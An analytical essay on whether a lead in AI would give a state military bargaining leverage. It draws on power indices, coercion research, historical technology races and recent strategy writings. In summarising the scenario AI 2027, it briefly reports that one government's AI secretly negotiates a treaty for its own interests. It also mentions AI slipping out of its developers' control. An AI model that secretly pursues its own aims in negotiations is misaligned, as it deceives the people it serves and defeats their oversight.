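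Even loyal allies can weaken the leader's position by relying on it too much. *Collective Deterrence* (Wolford, Landry and Galambos 2026) models a great power and its partners defending the status quo against a challenger. When the great power expects to do better in a war, deterrence improves but its partners free ride more. Whether a larger coalition strengthens deterrence depends on how far the great power dominates the coalition. An American AI lead could therefore make an attack on U.S. allies less likely but leave the United States to do more of the fighting if one came.

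## Checking predictions against past crises and wars

If the bargaining model is right, states with better prospects in a war should usually have got better terms from their rivals, whether or not they fought. Checking this requires a measure of power that covers many countries over a long period. The measure researchers use most is very bad at predicting how past disputes ended. This could be because the measure is poor, the model is wrong, or disputes are a bad test of it.

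### The capability index and the capability ratio

The Composite Index of National Capability (CINC) combines military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy consumption, total population and urban population. A country's score is its average share of the world total across these six measures. According to *The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter of an online text on conflict research, it is hard to find a study of conflict that doesn't use the index.

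The capability ratio is one side's share of the two sides' combined scores. If the leader scores 0.18 and the rival 0.12, the leader's ratio is 0.6. Nothing in the way researchers build the index justifies reading this ratio as the leader's probability of winning, even though the ratio form of the contest success function, with m at 1, would also give a probability of 0.6.

The index counts steel and population, which are reasonable measures for wars between mass armies, but it leaves out training, software and the quality of weapons. A nine-month AI lead would hardly affect it. If the leader's six shares were equal to begin with and new data centres raised its energy consumption by 12%, its score would rise by 2% at most.

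### How well measured power predicts disputes

Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, tested how well the capability ratio predicts the outcomes of militarised disputes. In these disputes, one state openly threatens, displays or uses force against another, according to the definition quoted in *Not All Bonds Are Created Equal* (2025). The ratio was barely better than random guessing.

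Carroll and Kenkel then built a better measure, the Dispute Outcome Expectations (DOE) score, from the same data. They gave CINC's components to a group of machine-learning algorithms as separate inputs, and the algorithms learned from past disputes how much each component mattered. The score estimates each side's chance of winning if the two fought. CINC, by contrast, always gives an extra 1% of the world's population the same weight as an extra 1% of the world's military spending.

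The DOE score was about ten times better than the capability ratio at predicting outcomes, but its improvement over guessing could still be modest because the ratio's was very small. For example, if the ratio removed 2% of the errors made by guessing, the DOE score would remove 20%.

Replacing the standard measure with DOE scores in 18 other studies that had used it as a control usually improved the statistical models' fit, including on data not used to estimate them. *The Balance of Power and War* treats the choice as less important, because the available measures are all strongly correlated and switching between them is unlikely to make a massive difference. Both views could be right, since two measures can both rate the United States as stronger than Denmark but give different results for closely matched countries, and those close cases matter more for an AI lead.

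A DOE score for the United States and China would still be a guess based on wars fought without AI. Wu (2026) found suggestive evidence that black-box algorithms' advantage over simpler models doesn't reliably carry over to a new domain.

### What a count of resources leaves out

The political scientist Michael Beckley argues in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that indexes like CINC exaggerate the strength of large, poor countries because they ignore the cost of feeding, policing and protecting their people. His rough measure of the resources left over for a contest with another state is GDP multiplied by GDP per person. If two countries have the same GDP but one has four times the population, CINC would tend to favour the more populous country, while Beckley's measure puts the other ahead by four to one. He points to 19th-century China, which had a larger economy than Britain but lost the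 Opium Wars. In his tests, the net measure did better than CINC at picking the winners of past disputes and wars.

A state's share of computing power has a similar weakness. If most of the leader's chips are serving paying customers, it has less to spare for a war than the total suggests, unless its government is willing to take them over.

Stephen Biddle argues in *Military Power* (2004) that how an army uses its forces matters more than its numbers or equipment. Since the First World War, armies have been able to survive modern firepower by spreading out, using cover, combining different kinds of unit and keeping reserves well behind the front. In March 1918, German troops broke through the British line with few tanks and only a modest advantage in numbers. In July 1944, British forces attacked near Caen with far more tanks and aircraft than the defenders had, but failed to break through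 the deep German defence.

Biddle attributes the very low American losses in the 1991 Gulf War to the combination of advanced weapons and Iraqi mistakes. The Iraqi army had dug in badly and posted few sentries, which made it more vulnerable to those weapons. A more skilful opponent would have lost much less to them. The fielding example assumed that AI doubles a unit's effectiveness against any rival, which is probably too simple given Biddle's evidence. AI might more than double effectiveness against a badly trained army and increase it much less against a good one.

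### Power compared with benefits

Powell argues that the risk of war depends on the gap between a state's power and its present share of the benefits. If he is right, strength alone shouldn't predict conflict.

This may be why tests that look only at power give confusing results. *The Balance of Power and War* runs two such tests on data from 1816 to 2014. In one, the stronger a country was relative to another, the more likely it was to start a confrontation. In the other, which ignored who started the fight, unequal pairs of countries were less likely to fight. The text presents these results as support for opposing theories, though both findings could be true if unequal pairs seldom fight and the stronger side starts most of the fights they do have.

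The effects are also small. The estimates in the first test imply that a country ten times as powerful as another has about 21% higher odds of starting a confrontation in a given year, while being neighbours multiplies the odds by about 23.

Reed and co-authors (2008) tested whether conflict was more likely when the distribution of power differed from the distribution of benefits. Their conclusions didn't support the simple prediction that conflict is always most likely when a strong state has a small share of the benefits. When Carroll and Kenkel repeated the analysis with the DOE score, they found that the probability of conflict was, as predicted, always highest when the state with the smallest share of benefits had a preponderance of power.

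The new result is the best statistical support for the status quo threshold, but that support isn't very strong. The conclusion changed with a better measure of power, and it could change again with a better measure of benefits, which are at least as hard to measure. The test is also about when conflict starts, not how much the stronger state gained.

### Why stronger states' threats often fail

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) collects 210 cases in which a state demanded a material change in the status quo and threatened force if the target refused. The targets complied in full 87 times, or 41%. *How Coercive Diplomacy Works* (2025) gives a lower historical success rate for such demands, 35%. Art and Cronin, whom Cebul cites, reviewed 15 prominent American attempts and found no complete successes.

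Sechser found that threats worked less often when they came from the side that spent more on its military.

| Challenger's military spending | Number of threats | Target complied in full |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than the target's | 163 | 36% |
| Lower than the target's | 47 | 60% |

Sechser cautions that simple comparisons like this can't replace an analysis that accounts for other differences between the cases. He offers an explanation in an earlier paper, *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010), arguing that a target worries about its reputation because giving in once may invite more demands. A challenger that understood this could ask for less or offer something in return, but strong challengers are more likely to underestimate the target's concern and so compensate it too little.

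Suppose that giving in to the AI leader would do the rival 0.05 in reputational damage by encouraging later demands. At p = 0.66, the rival then concedes at most 0.71 instead of 0.76. A leader that overlooks this and issues a final demand for 0.76 gets a war, although it could have had 0.71 peacefully. If the reputational damage exceeds 0.2, the bargaining range disappears, and the rival will reject any demand that would satisfy the leader.

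Sechser's main case is Finland's refusal to cede islands to Stalin in 1939. UVA Batten's *Putin is discovering that overwhelming military power can be a curse* compares it with Ukraine in 2022. Both wars followed failed threats from Moscow, and in both the weaker country fought much better than the invader had expected. Apart from any effect of reputation, the threats may have failed partly because Moscow's advantage was smaller than it looked.

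A later test separates the two explanations a little better. Sechser (2018), in *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining*, analyzed more than 200 threats and found support for the idea that targets give in more readily when they don't expect further challenges. An AI leader would have trouble creating that expectation, because its models will probably be better next year and everyone knows it could make new demands. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* makes a related argument, that power makes a state's threats more believable but its promises to stop less so. Its evidence comes from a survey experiment in which Americans responded to a hypothetical dispute with China, so it concerns citizens' reactions rather than governments' decisions.

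Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019), in *Coercion and Provocation*, observe that threats and force often seem to strengthen a target's resolve when they should weaken it. They suggest reputation and honour as reasons, and also consider other possible explanations.

A more mundane explanation for Sechser's table is that stronger states ask for more. Sechser notes in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* that larger demands carry a greater risk of war, but as the earlier example showed, a risky demand can still bring more on average than a safe one. The proportion of threats that succeed is therefore a poor measure of leverage unless the researcher also knows what the challenger asked for.

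Sechser also found that threats worked 50% of the time when the challenger mobilised troops or staged a military demonstration, and 12.5% of the time when it didn't. This suggests that an AI lead in drones would give more leverage than one in finding software flaws, which lose most of their value once revealed.

### What the record of disputes leaves out

Most of the leverage in the bargaining model would not appear in these datasets, because a rival that can see it would lose a war concedes early, perhaps before anyone makes a threat. Sechser counts only cases with an explicit demand, so his dataset excludes concessions made without one. It also excludes faits accomplis, which are one of the easier ways for a modestly stronger state to gain.

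Suppose there are 1,000 pairs of states, and one state in each pair scores higher on an index of power. In 900 pairs, both governments agree that this state is stronger, and it gets better terms without a dispute. In the other 100, the lower-scoring state has an advantage that the index misses, such as better officers, so it refuses to concede and wins half of the resulting disputes. The index correctly predicts which state does better in 950 of the 1,000 pairs, but a researcher who studied only the 100 recorded disputes would conclude that it predicts no better than chance.

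Political scientists call this a selection effect. Lake and Wan (2025) note that most early studies looked only at wars that happened. War turned out to be quite rare once researchers included every pair of states that could have fought. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, apply the same reasoning to nuclear threats. They expect capabilities to influence the outcome of a crisis if governments hadn't already taken them into account when deciding to enter it.

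Including the peaceful pairs isn't enough if the researcher only measures how often pairs fight. Suppose the rival's war costs are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.4, only the rival knows them, and a refused demand leads to war. The leader's best demand is then p + 0.15, where p is its chance of winning. It demands 0.65 when p is 0.5 and 0.81 when p is 0.66, but the chance of war is about 38% both times because the demand rises by exactly as much as p. Ramsay and two co-authors (2012) discuss this result, sometimes called neutrality, and the conditions under which it fails. If the states are risk-averse, for instance, helping the weaker state can make war less likely even though that state then demands more.

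Selection can't fully explain the capability ratio's poor predictions, however. In the last example, the leader wins 66% of the wars it fights when p is 0.66, so a good measure of its odds should predict victories even if it doesn't predict wars. That pattern would disappear only if hidden strengths were concentrated on the weaker-looking side, as they were among the 1,000 pairs. Carroll and Kenkel made much better predictions about the same kind of dispute using the same data, so much of the ratio's failure must come from how it combines the data.

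### Evidence that would count against the model

The model explains nothing if its defenders can always appeal to hidden strengths or hidden costs. A fair test would measure changes in terms and require independent estimates of what each side expected a war to cost.

The best cases would be sudden, visible shifts in power that had nothing to do with the dispute, such as the collapse of one side's main ally. In the running example, a shift in the leader's odds from 0.5 to 0.56 should not change the terms, while a shift to 0.7 should improve them by 10 to 30 percentage points. The model would be a poor guide to leverage if there had been many of these larger shifts between states without nuclear weapons and the terms had hardly ever changed. It would also be a poor guide if, in disputes where neither side could take what it wanted, terms changed as readily below the threshold as above it.

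A war could count against the bargaining model if both governments had similar estimates of their odds of winning, expected no shift in power, and had rulers with no personal stake in fighting. Neither of Fearon's two explanations for war, private information and commitment problems, would then apply.

Lindley and Schildkraut suggest another source of evidence, the record of states that start wars. They reason that if such states intend to win, their defeats suggest miscalculation. A single defeat doesn't show much, since a leader who correctly estimates a 0.66 chance of winning should still lose about one war in three. The average over many wars is more useful. With an even division and war costs of 0.1, a state that starts a war for gain should have at least a 0.6 chance of winning. If such states won much less than 60% of the time, either they misjudged their odds or the model's costs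 were wrong. Preventive wars would have to be counted separately, because a declining state may rationally attack at even odds.

The model has so far passed one reasonable test, the repeat of Reed and co-authors' analysis, but nobody has run the more demanding test on terms across many disputes. It is therefore useful for working out what follows from an estimate of the odds, but there is little historical support for any particular number.

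### How wide an error band to use

An analyst who turns a measured AI lead into odds of winning should expect large errors, because even the best measure built from a century or more of disputes leaves much of their outcome unexplained. *Fighting in the Shadow of Intervention*, by rjcarroll, uses machine learning to estimate how likely outside powers are to intervene in a civil war, then tests whether that likelihood affects whether such wars start. Allowing for errors in the estimates made the margins of uncertainty around the main results about three times as wide. Measurement was the source of 92% of the uncertainty about the deterrent effect of expected help for the government.

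For the nine-month lead, the simplest way to include such errors is to let the true ratio of effective power be higher or lower than the measured 1.25 by some factor.

| Possible error in the ratio | True ratio | Leader's chance of winning if m = 1 | If m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Up to a factor of 1.25 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 0.50 to 0.61 | 0.50 to 0.79 |
| Up to a factor of 1.5 | 0.83 to 1.88 | 0.45 to 0.65 | 0.37 to 0.87 |
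| Up to a factor of 2 | 0.63 to 2.50 | 0.38 to 0.71 | 0.20 to 0.94 |

The m = 3 column is better here. A low m partly reflects strengths that researchers failed to measure, so combining it with a wide error band counts some of the uncertainty about those strengths twice.

No study gives the right factor for AI. In the fielding example, the peak ratio is 1.25, but it could be anywhere from 1.15 to 1.60 depending on how fast the leader equips its forces, even before allowing for any difference in skill. A factor of 1.5 therefore seems a sensible minimum for an analyst who knows only how many months ahead the leader is. This puts the leader's chance between 0.37 and 0.87, or roughly 25 percentage points either side of the central estimate. Good evidence on how many units have AI and how they perform in exercises might justify a factor of 1.25 and a band of about 15 points either side.

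Both bands include the 0.6 threshold, and the wider one extends well below an even chance, so a nine-month lead in models does not establish that the leader has any leverage, or even that it is the stronger side. With m at 3 and a possible error of a factor of 1.5, the measured ratio would have to be above about 1.72 for the whole band to be above the threshold. That is close to the 1.75 in the case where both sides equip everyone within a year.

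Governments have better information than outside analysts, but it is still imperfect. If the leading state's government held an estimate at the top of the wider band and the rival's government held one at the bottom, the two estimates would differ by 0.5, far more than the 0.2 at which a deal becomes impossible.

### Which past technology leads are fair comparisons

Colonial wars, in which small European forces with modern guns beat much larger armies, are poor comparisons for the United States and China, although people who expect a great deal from an AI lead often cite them. The winners were usually decades ahead, richer per person and better organised, and their opponents had little chance of making the same weapons. The 1991 Gulf War is a poor comparison for a similar reason, since Biddle's account shows that Iraqi mistakes contributed to the outcome.

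A fairer comparison would involve two states with similar resources and skill, and a technology that the one behind can copy within a few years. Britain's battleship HMS Dreadnought, completed in 1906, made existing battleships obsolete, but Germany had comparable ships in service by 1909. Britain stayed ahead mainly because it could build more of them. The new design also hurt Britain by devaluing older battleships, in which it had been far superior. A leader in AI with large conventional forces could likewise make its own equipment less valuable.

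Prussia's wars are a useful test because the advantage in rifles changed sides. In 1866 Prussian infantry had a breech-loading rifle that fired several times as fast as the Austrian muzzle-loader, and Prussia won in seven weeks. France adopted a better rifle the same year. In 1870 the French rifle had a much longer range than the Prussian one, yet Prussia won again, with better artillery and a more efficient system for mobilising and commanding its troops. An observer who credited the 1866 victory to the rifle would have expected France to win in 1870.

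In 1940, Germany defeated France with fewer tanks than the Allies had, and many German tanks had thinner armour. Britain and France had invented the tank and fielded it before Germany did in the First World War, but Germany had since worked out a better way to use it.

These cases are too few to estimate anything from, and writers tend to remember the technologies that seemed to matter. The American nuclear monopoly, which lasted four years, is the obvious case of a weapon that no skill with older weapons could offset. It would be the right comparison for an AI capability that made a rival's existing forces useless all at once. The battleships and rifles are a closer comparison for a lead that reaches the armed forces unit by unit.

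## Judging published claims about what an AI lead would buy

Few people who write about an AI race estimate the leader's chance of winning a war or the losses it would cause. Most write that the leader would dominate, or that its rival would have to accept a deal. Those predictions still depend on both estimates, which a reader can often infer by asking what would have to be true for the rival to give in.

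If an author gives the side with a nine-month lead a 0.95 chance of victory, the effective-power ratio of 1.25 from the fielding example would require a decisiveness parameter (m) of about 13, nearly four times Hwang's estimate for the Second World War. With m at 3, the ratio would have to be about 2.7. To support the claim, the author would need to argue either that a war between AI powers would be far more predictable than past wars or that AI would add much more to an army than the example assumes, either of which could be true.

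Historical comparisons and phrasing can also hide assumptions. Comparing the rival to Iraq in 1991 assumes that the rival has no nuclear weapons and can't copy the leader's equipment. A sentence that begins "once a state has superintelligence" leaves out the months before that point, when its rival could still act.

Six questions cover most of what the bargaining model needs:

- How large is the lead, and how long does it last?
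- How does better AI become military power?
- How sharply do the odds of winning respond?
- What would retaliation cost the leader?
- What does the rival do before the balance shifts?
- What do third states do?

Six well-known works from June 2024 to April 2025 answer them very differently.

### Two plans for winning

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the most detailed case for dominance in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years could then be as decisive as the 20 to 30 year technological lead that he says the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991. He adds that a lead of months might be enough if AI improved very quickly.

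A century of military progress in a decade is ten times the normal pace. At that rate, a nine-month lead would equal seven and a half years of ordinary progress, and matching the Gulf War gap would take a lead of at least two years. The claim about months therefore rests mainly on superhuman hacking that could shut down an opponent's forces before anyone had built many new weapons.

Aschenbrenner also expects robot factories to bring economic growth of tens of percent a year. If two economies started at the same size and one grew 30% a year while the other grew 3%, the first would be ten times as large after a decade. But if the second also switched to 30% growth nine months later, the first would stay only 19% larger, so the economic argument holds only if the rival takes years to follow.

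His main evidence is the Gulf War. The coalition's ground war took 100 hours, and by his figures the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. In Biddle's account, Iraqi mistakes mattered too, which makes the war weaker evidence about technology than it looks. It is even weaker evidence about leverage, because Iraq refused to leave Kuwait before the United Nations deadline in January 1991. The coalition's enormous advantage let it win with few losses, but it still had to fight to get the terms it wanted.

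On nuclear weapons, Aschenbrenner expects better sensors to find submarines, tiny drones to sabotage missiles and AI to transform missile defence. He cites Iran's 2024 attack on Israel, when the defenders reportedly intercepted 99% of about 300 missiles. If the same defences faced 300 nuclear warheads, three would get through on average, and the chance of stopping them all would be about 5%. The best available precedent therefore falls far short of a reliable nuclear defence. It isn't his whole argument, though, because he expects the leader to have thousands of interceptors for each missile.

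Aschenbrenner proposes surprisingly mild terms. Once the United States is clearly going to win, it would offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for non-proliferation and safety rules. Under the bargaining model, the leader would get at least 0.9 of the prize if victory were certain and retaliation impossible. Aschenbrenner would settle for less, partly to avoid a last-ditch attack. But China would be relying on a promise it could no longer enforce. Under the earlier assumptions, a rival facing certain defeat would accept a deal only if it thought the chance of an honest promise was above 67%, even after receiving the largest possible concession at the start. Aschenbrenner acknowledges this danger only in a footnote, where he says each side will have a big incentive to disable the other's computing clusters before it is too late.

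Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave other countries a much larger part in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). In his proposal, a coalition of democracies would gain an advantage in AI, even if only a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, scaling quickly and keeping chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use military superiority as the stick and a share of AI's benefits as the carrot. As more countries joined, the adversaries would eventually be better off giving up the contest and accepting the same bargain.

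Only the stick is leverage in the narrow sense. The carrot is payment, and exclusion from it is economic pressure. Suppose the rival loses 0.15 of the prize by being shut out, and the coalition loses 0.05 in trade. By the rule used earlier for chip cut-offs, the rival would concede half the difference, or 0.05, to be let in. That gain doesn't depend on a threat of war, so nuclear weapons don't cancel it, but it is far too small to make a great power stop competing. Most of the pressure would have to come from the stick, and Amodei didn't say how large the lead had to be or how military superiority would get around a nuclear arsenal.

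The physicist Max Tegmark criticized the plan on different grounds in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He thinks companies will probably build human-level AI before anyone knows how to control it, and that a Western race would virtually guarantee a Chinese one, so both countries would lose, whichever finished first. He would rather both adopted national safety standards that permit controllable AI tools and hold back the rest. His objection matters for bargaining because a government can't use a system it doesn't control as leverage. The leader's chance of winning shouldn't include victories by an AI the leader no longer controls.

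### Arguments that a race would backfire

In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (February 2025), Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of the RAND research organisation argue for preparing for a sudden "wonder weapon" but do not forecast one. Their examples include cyberattacks that disable an opponent's ability to retaliate and "fog-of-war machines" that make battlefield information untrustworthy. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lists these alongside Aschenbrenner's examples. But Mitre and Predd also note that new technology has rarely changed the military balance at once, with nuclear weapons the exception, and that a military's ability to adopt an invention usually matters more than being first. Their view is close to the fielding example with a small chance of a jump added. It implies that a lead would probably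 give modest leverage, but would give a great deal if the jump happened. They also warn that states may act on the expectation of a shift before it has happened.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the dominance argument for the sake of discussion and asks what a rational rival would do. It says that AI would give a decisive military advantage only if it produced a leap in military power and defeated nuclear deterrence. With gradual progress, other states would keep up or intervene. If both conditions hold, a nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres or chip factories while it still could.

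They find only three ways for the leader to avoid this. The rival might not understand what is at stake, but then there is no race to win. The leader might hide its progress, which is unlikely for a project that needs so much electricity, hardware and staff. Or the rival might think it could win, which means the race is close and nobody has time for safety. Espionage is a related problem for the leader, because the lead doesn't last if the rival can steal the research, and the rival has more reason to attack if it can't.

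Katzke and Futerman conclude that the contest is a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if it expects the other to. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 11% likely to do so.

The result depends mostly on the value of 2 assigned to racing alone. If that value were 9, the state would need to be 50% sure of the other's restraint before holding back itself. If it were more than 10, racing would always be the better choice and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman choose a low figure because they think a race brings a high risk of war, loss of control and the end of democratic checks at home. Aschenbrenner would choose a much higher one. The two sides can agree completely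 on the military effect of superintelligence and still disagree about which game the states are in.

*AI 2027* (April 2025) is a month-by-month scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors. In the scenario, China steals an advanced American model early in 2027 but stays about two months behind. In the fielding example, a two-month lead would give a peak ratio of only 1.06. With m at 3, the chance of winning would be 0.54, which is below the threshold for a credible threat. The lead matters in the scenario because AI has taken over AI research and is making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Officials worry that a six-month lead might let one side blind the other through cyberwarfare, and both governments consider attacking first.

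Both of the scenario's endings include a treaty that AI systems largely negotiate, so neither is a simple conquest. In both, at least one government's AI is secretly bargaining for itself. The other works mostly assume, as the bargaining model does, that the terms a state's negotiators accept are good for the state. The scenario isn't evidence that this assumption will fail, but it describes a way it could.

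### The answers side by side

The sixth work is *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. It compares a state that alone has superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs, but its main proposal is about how rivals would prevent any state from reaching that position.

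| Work | Size of lead | Route to military power | Odds of winning | Cost of retaliation | Rival before the shift | Third states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | Stated: 1–3 years, perhaps months | Stated: faster research, robot factories, hacking | Implied: near certain | Stated: AI removes it | Stated in a footnote: may attack clusters | Implied: democracies follow the United States |
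| *Machines of Loving Grace* | Missing | Implied | Implied: rival won't fight | Missing | Missing | Stated: join for the benefits |
| Katzke and Futerman | Missing | Stated: a sudden leap | Stated: decisive, for the sake of argument | Stated: AI must remove it | Stated: steals or attacks | Implied: Russia may attack too |
| Mitre and Predd | Missing | Stated: adoption matters most | Implied: usually a gradual change | Implied: might fail | Stated: may act early | Missing |
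| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Missing | Stated: new superweapons | Implied: near certain | Stated: AI could remove it | Stated: sabotage | Stated in part: keep AI from rogue actors |
| *AI 2027* | Stated: about two months | Stated: hacking, then robot factories | Implied: rises very fast | Stated as a fear | Stated: theft, then possible attack | Implied: mostly bystanders |

None of the six works gives the odds of winning as a number. That is understandable, since nobody has good data, but all the terms of a settlement follow from those odds. The table also helps explain why the works reach such different conclusions about policy. Katzke and Futerman agree with Aschenbrenner about what superintelligence would do to a war once it existed, but disagree with him about what the rival would do before then.

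### Sabotage as the rival's leverage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals disable the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres if necessary. Hendrycks and his co-authors think sabotage is easy enough that this already describes the position of the AI superpowers, whether or not anyone has announced it. In bargaining terms, the rival has leverage now that it will lose later. It can threaten an attack well short of all-out war unless the leader slows down.

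The leader will give in only if sabotage is likely enough to work. Suppose the leader holds 0.5 of the prize and expects 0.95 if its project succeeds. Suppose also that successful sabotage would end the project and do a further 0.1 of damage, and that failed sabotage would not harm the leader.

| What the leader expects if its project succeeds | Damage from successful sabotage | Success rate needed to deter the leader |
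|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0.1 | 62% |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 82% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 47% |

A leader that expects dominance is harder to deter than one that expects a modest gain, so the threat has to be most reliable in the case that Hendrycks and his co-authors worry about. Threatening more damage helps deter such a leader, but an attack that does damage equal to half the value of the prize is a large step towards the war it is meant to replace.

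The rival also has to be willing to carry out the threat, and the main reason to doubt the proposal is that the rival may not be. If the leader's success would reduce the rival's share from 0.5 to 0.05, and sabotage works 60% of the time, an attempt to end the project for good is worth 0.27 to the rival. With nuclear damage of 5, the rival would accept a risk of nuclear war of up to about 5%. If sabotage would only delay the project by a year, the attempt is worth about 0.03, and the rival would accept a risk of only about 0.5%.

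A delay can be worth more than that in a close race. If a leader who is nine months ahead loses a year, a rival that keeps working ends up three months ahead. The former leader then has the same reason to sabotage the rival. Two states that could each do this repeatedly might both decide that racing was pointless, which is the stable outcome the proposal needs. For that to happen, each state must be able to reach the other's project. A state that moved its computing underground, or spread it over many sites, would be harder to sabotage than its rival. But Katzke and Futerman argue that heavy security tends to concentrate a project in one place, which makes it more vulnerable to a single strike.

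Critics also doubt that a rival could tell when to act. Attacking every large data centre would mean constant war, but a rival that waited for proof might act too late. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered such objections later in 2025, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argued that deterrence doesn't need perfectly clear red lines or perfect intelligence, and that critics should compare it with the alternatives. That is a fair reply to anyone who demands certainty, but it is less convincing about delay, because imperfect intelligence makes the rival less sure that an attack is worthwhile, and the expected gain may already be small.

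Evidence since then suggests that observation is harder than it seemed. If outsiders can misjudge the computing power behind Claude models, a rival watching data centres could misjudge how far along a project was. Algorithms are also hard to destroy, since copies can survive a strike that ruins the building.

### If a decisive advantage is possible

Amadori and colleagues describe the belief that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, enough to neutralise all its opponents with little loss or risk. If that belief were correct, war would be worth, say, 0.95 to the leader, so the rival couldn't keep more than 0.05 under any bargaining rule. With a smaller advantage, the outcome still depends on who makes the final offer.

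Such an advantage would probably change the terms only past a threshold, even if AI itself improved smoothly. In the earlier nuclear example, a leader certain to win has no credible threat until the chance of retaliation falls below 8%, so the terms don't change as that chance falls from 50% to 10%. Just below 8%, the leader's share stays near 0.5 if the rival makes the final offer. It jumps to 0.75 if they split the saving from avoiding war, and to the whole prize if the leader makes the final offer, because a rival certain to lose would concede everything to avoid war.

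The threshold applies to the government's confidence. If a disarming strike either works completely or fails completely, the leading country's government must be more than 92% sure that it will work. An AI might correctly predict that the strike would succeed and still fail to convince the people who had to order it. The rival would concede only if it also believed the strike would succeed. Fearon's argument that nobody could check such an estimate is therefore an objection to the leverage as well as to the strike.

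In principle, a state that stayed ahead for decades, with others unable to copy it, might gradually become as dominant as one that made a sudden leap. But Katzke and Futerman expect rivals to intervene or catch up long before then.

### If it is not

Progress is gradual in the fielding example, but the nine-month lead still makes a threat against a rival without nuclear weapons credible if m is above about 1.8. It therefore seems too strong to conclude, as people who reject the idea of a decisive advantage sometimes do, that a lead would change very little. Katzke and Futerman, for example, expect other states to maintain rough parity if progress is gradual.

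Against a nuclear rival, the remaining gains come mostly from moves that don't need a threat of all-out war, such as a minor fait accompli or Amodei's carrot. An author who expects these gains should say so, because they would justify a much smaller risk than world dominance would. If a lead is worth 0.06 of the value of a distant disputed territory, it isn't worth a 2% chance of a nuclear war that does damage of 5 times that value, because the expected loss is 0.10.

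### What the authors and events have changed

Amodei has since filled in some of the missing answers in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He writes that he isn't sure nuclear deterrence would hold against very powerful AI, which might find submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. He also suggests that a state could be taken over through surveillance and propaganda without any single moment that would justify a nuclear response. He allows that none of this may be feasible but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on that. This is a sensible reason for caution about a Chinese lead. It gives much less support to the idea that an American lead would bring leverage, because a leading state that only might escape retaliation doesn't have a credible threat.

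In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei also writes that a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. About 450 years of military technology separate the two, so the comparison implies progress around 150 times faster than normal. Aschenbrenner's figure is ten times or a little more. Three years is also four times the gap in the running example. The usual Chinese lag has been about seven months, so even someone who fully accepts Amodei's comparison can't apply it to the lead that exists.

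Claims about how fast AI would improve have proved more accurate than claims about how long a lead would last. AI now speeds up AI research, and the jump in hacking ability during 2026 is the kind of sudden change that the dominance argument depends on. But Aschenbrenner's lead of one to three years hasn't appeared in the models themselves. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds that the forecasts about computing and energy held up better than those about political coalitions, and that commercial deals and looser export controls went against the security response Aschenbrenner expected. This weakens his argument, because he expected the long lead to come partly from that response. Nobody has shown that AI can find a nuclear power's submarines or stop its missiles, so the most important step in the case for dominance has gained little support.

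The rival's beliefs are harder to judge. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues judged that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. That weakens the assumption of an all-out Chinese effort and makes an early Chinese attack less likely. American publications could change China's stance. Katzke and Futerman note that Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently on top, gives Chinese and Russian leaders a clear reason to worry. If a rival's leaders believe such a forecast, it changes what they expect for their own country, whether or not the forecast is right.

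A rival may also draw the wrong conclusion from calls for restraint. In May 2026, Anthropic's *2028* argued that the United States and its allies must stay ahead and had only a limited time to set the terms of the competition. The newsletter ChinAI, in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, accused the company of unfounded confidence. Three weeks after publishing *2028*, Anthropic warned that AI might be able to design its own successors within two years, and called on the leading laboratories to slow down or pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the company had confidentially filed for a stock market listing a few days earlier. A company can want both a lead and a pause without contradiction, but a rival has an obvious reason to suspect that a pause proposed by the leading state would preserve that state's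 lead.

Third states may be less willing to follow a leader than the 2024 plans assumed. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Tom Reed raised the possibility that countries would build open models that follow closely behind the American ones. Anton Leicht replied that a follower only four months behind would put the United States under time pressure, because every other country and armed group would soon have whatever it had just developed. He added that such a follower would also threaten the revenue of very large American companies. The time pressure matters more for leverage, because a four-month lead leaves little time to equip an army, negotiate and collect concessions. In his newer version of the coalition, Amodei tries to make membership more attractive by letting each member keep full authority over its own affairs, and he hopes the whole world will eventually join.

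Kokotajlo has moved furthest from the race that *AI 2027* described. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* sets out his proposal for a verified deal between the United States and China. The deal would ban rapid AI-driven improvement, delaying superintelligence until around 2040, and would require the largest training centres to publish their research. Companies in several countries would reach similar levels of ability. If the deal broke down, the two sides would destroy the computing power built under it, possibly with kill switches that each rival controlled.

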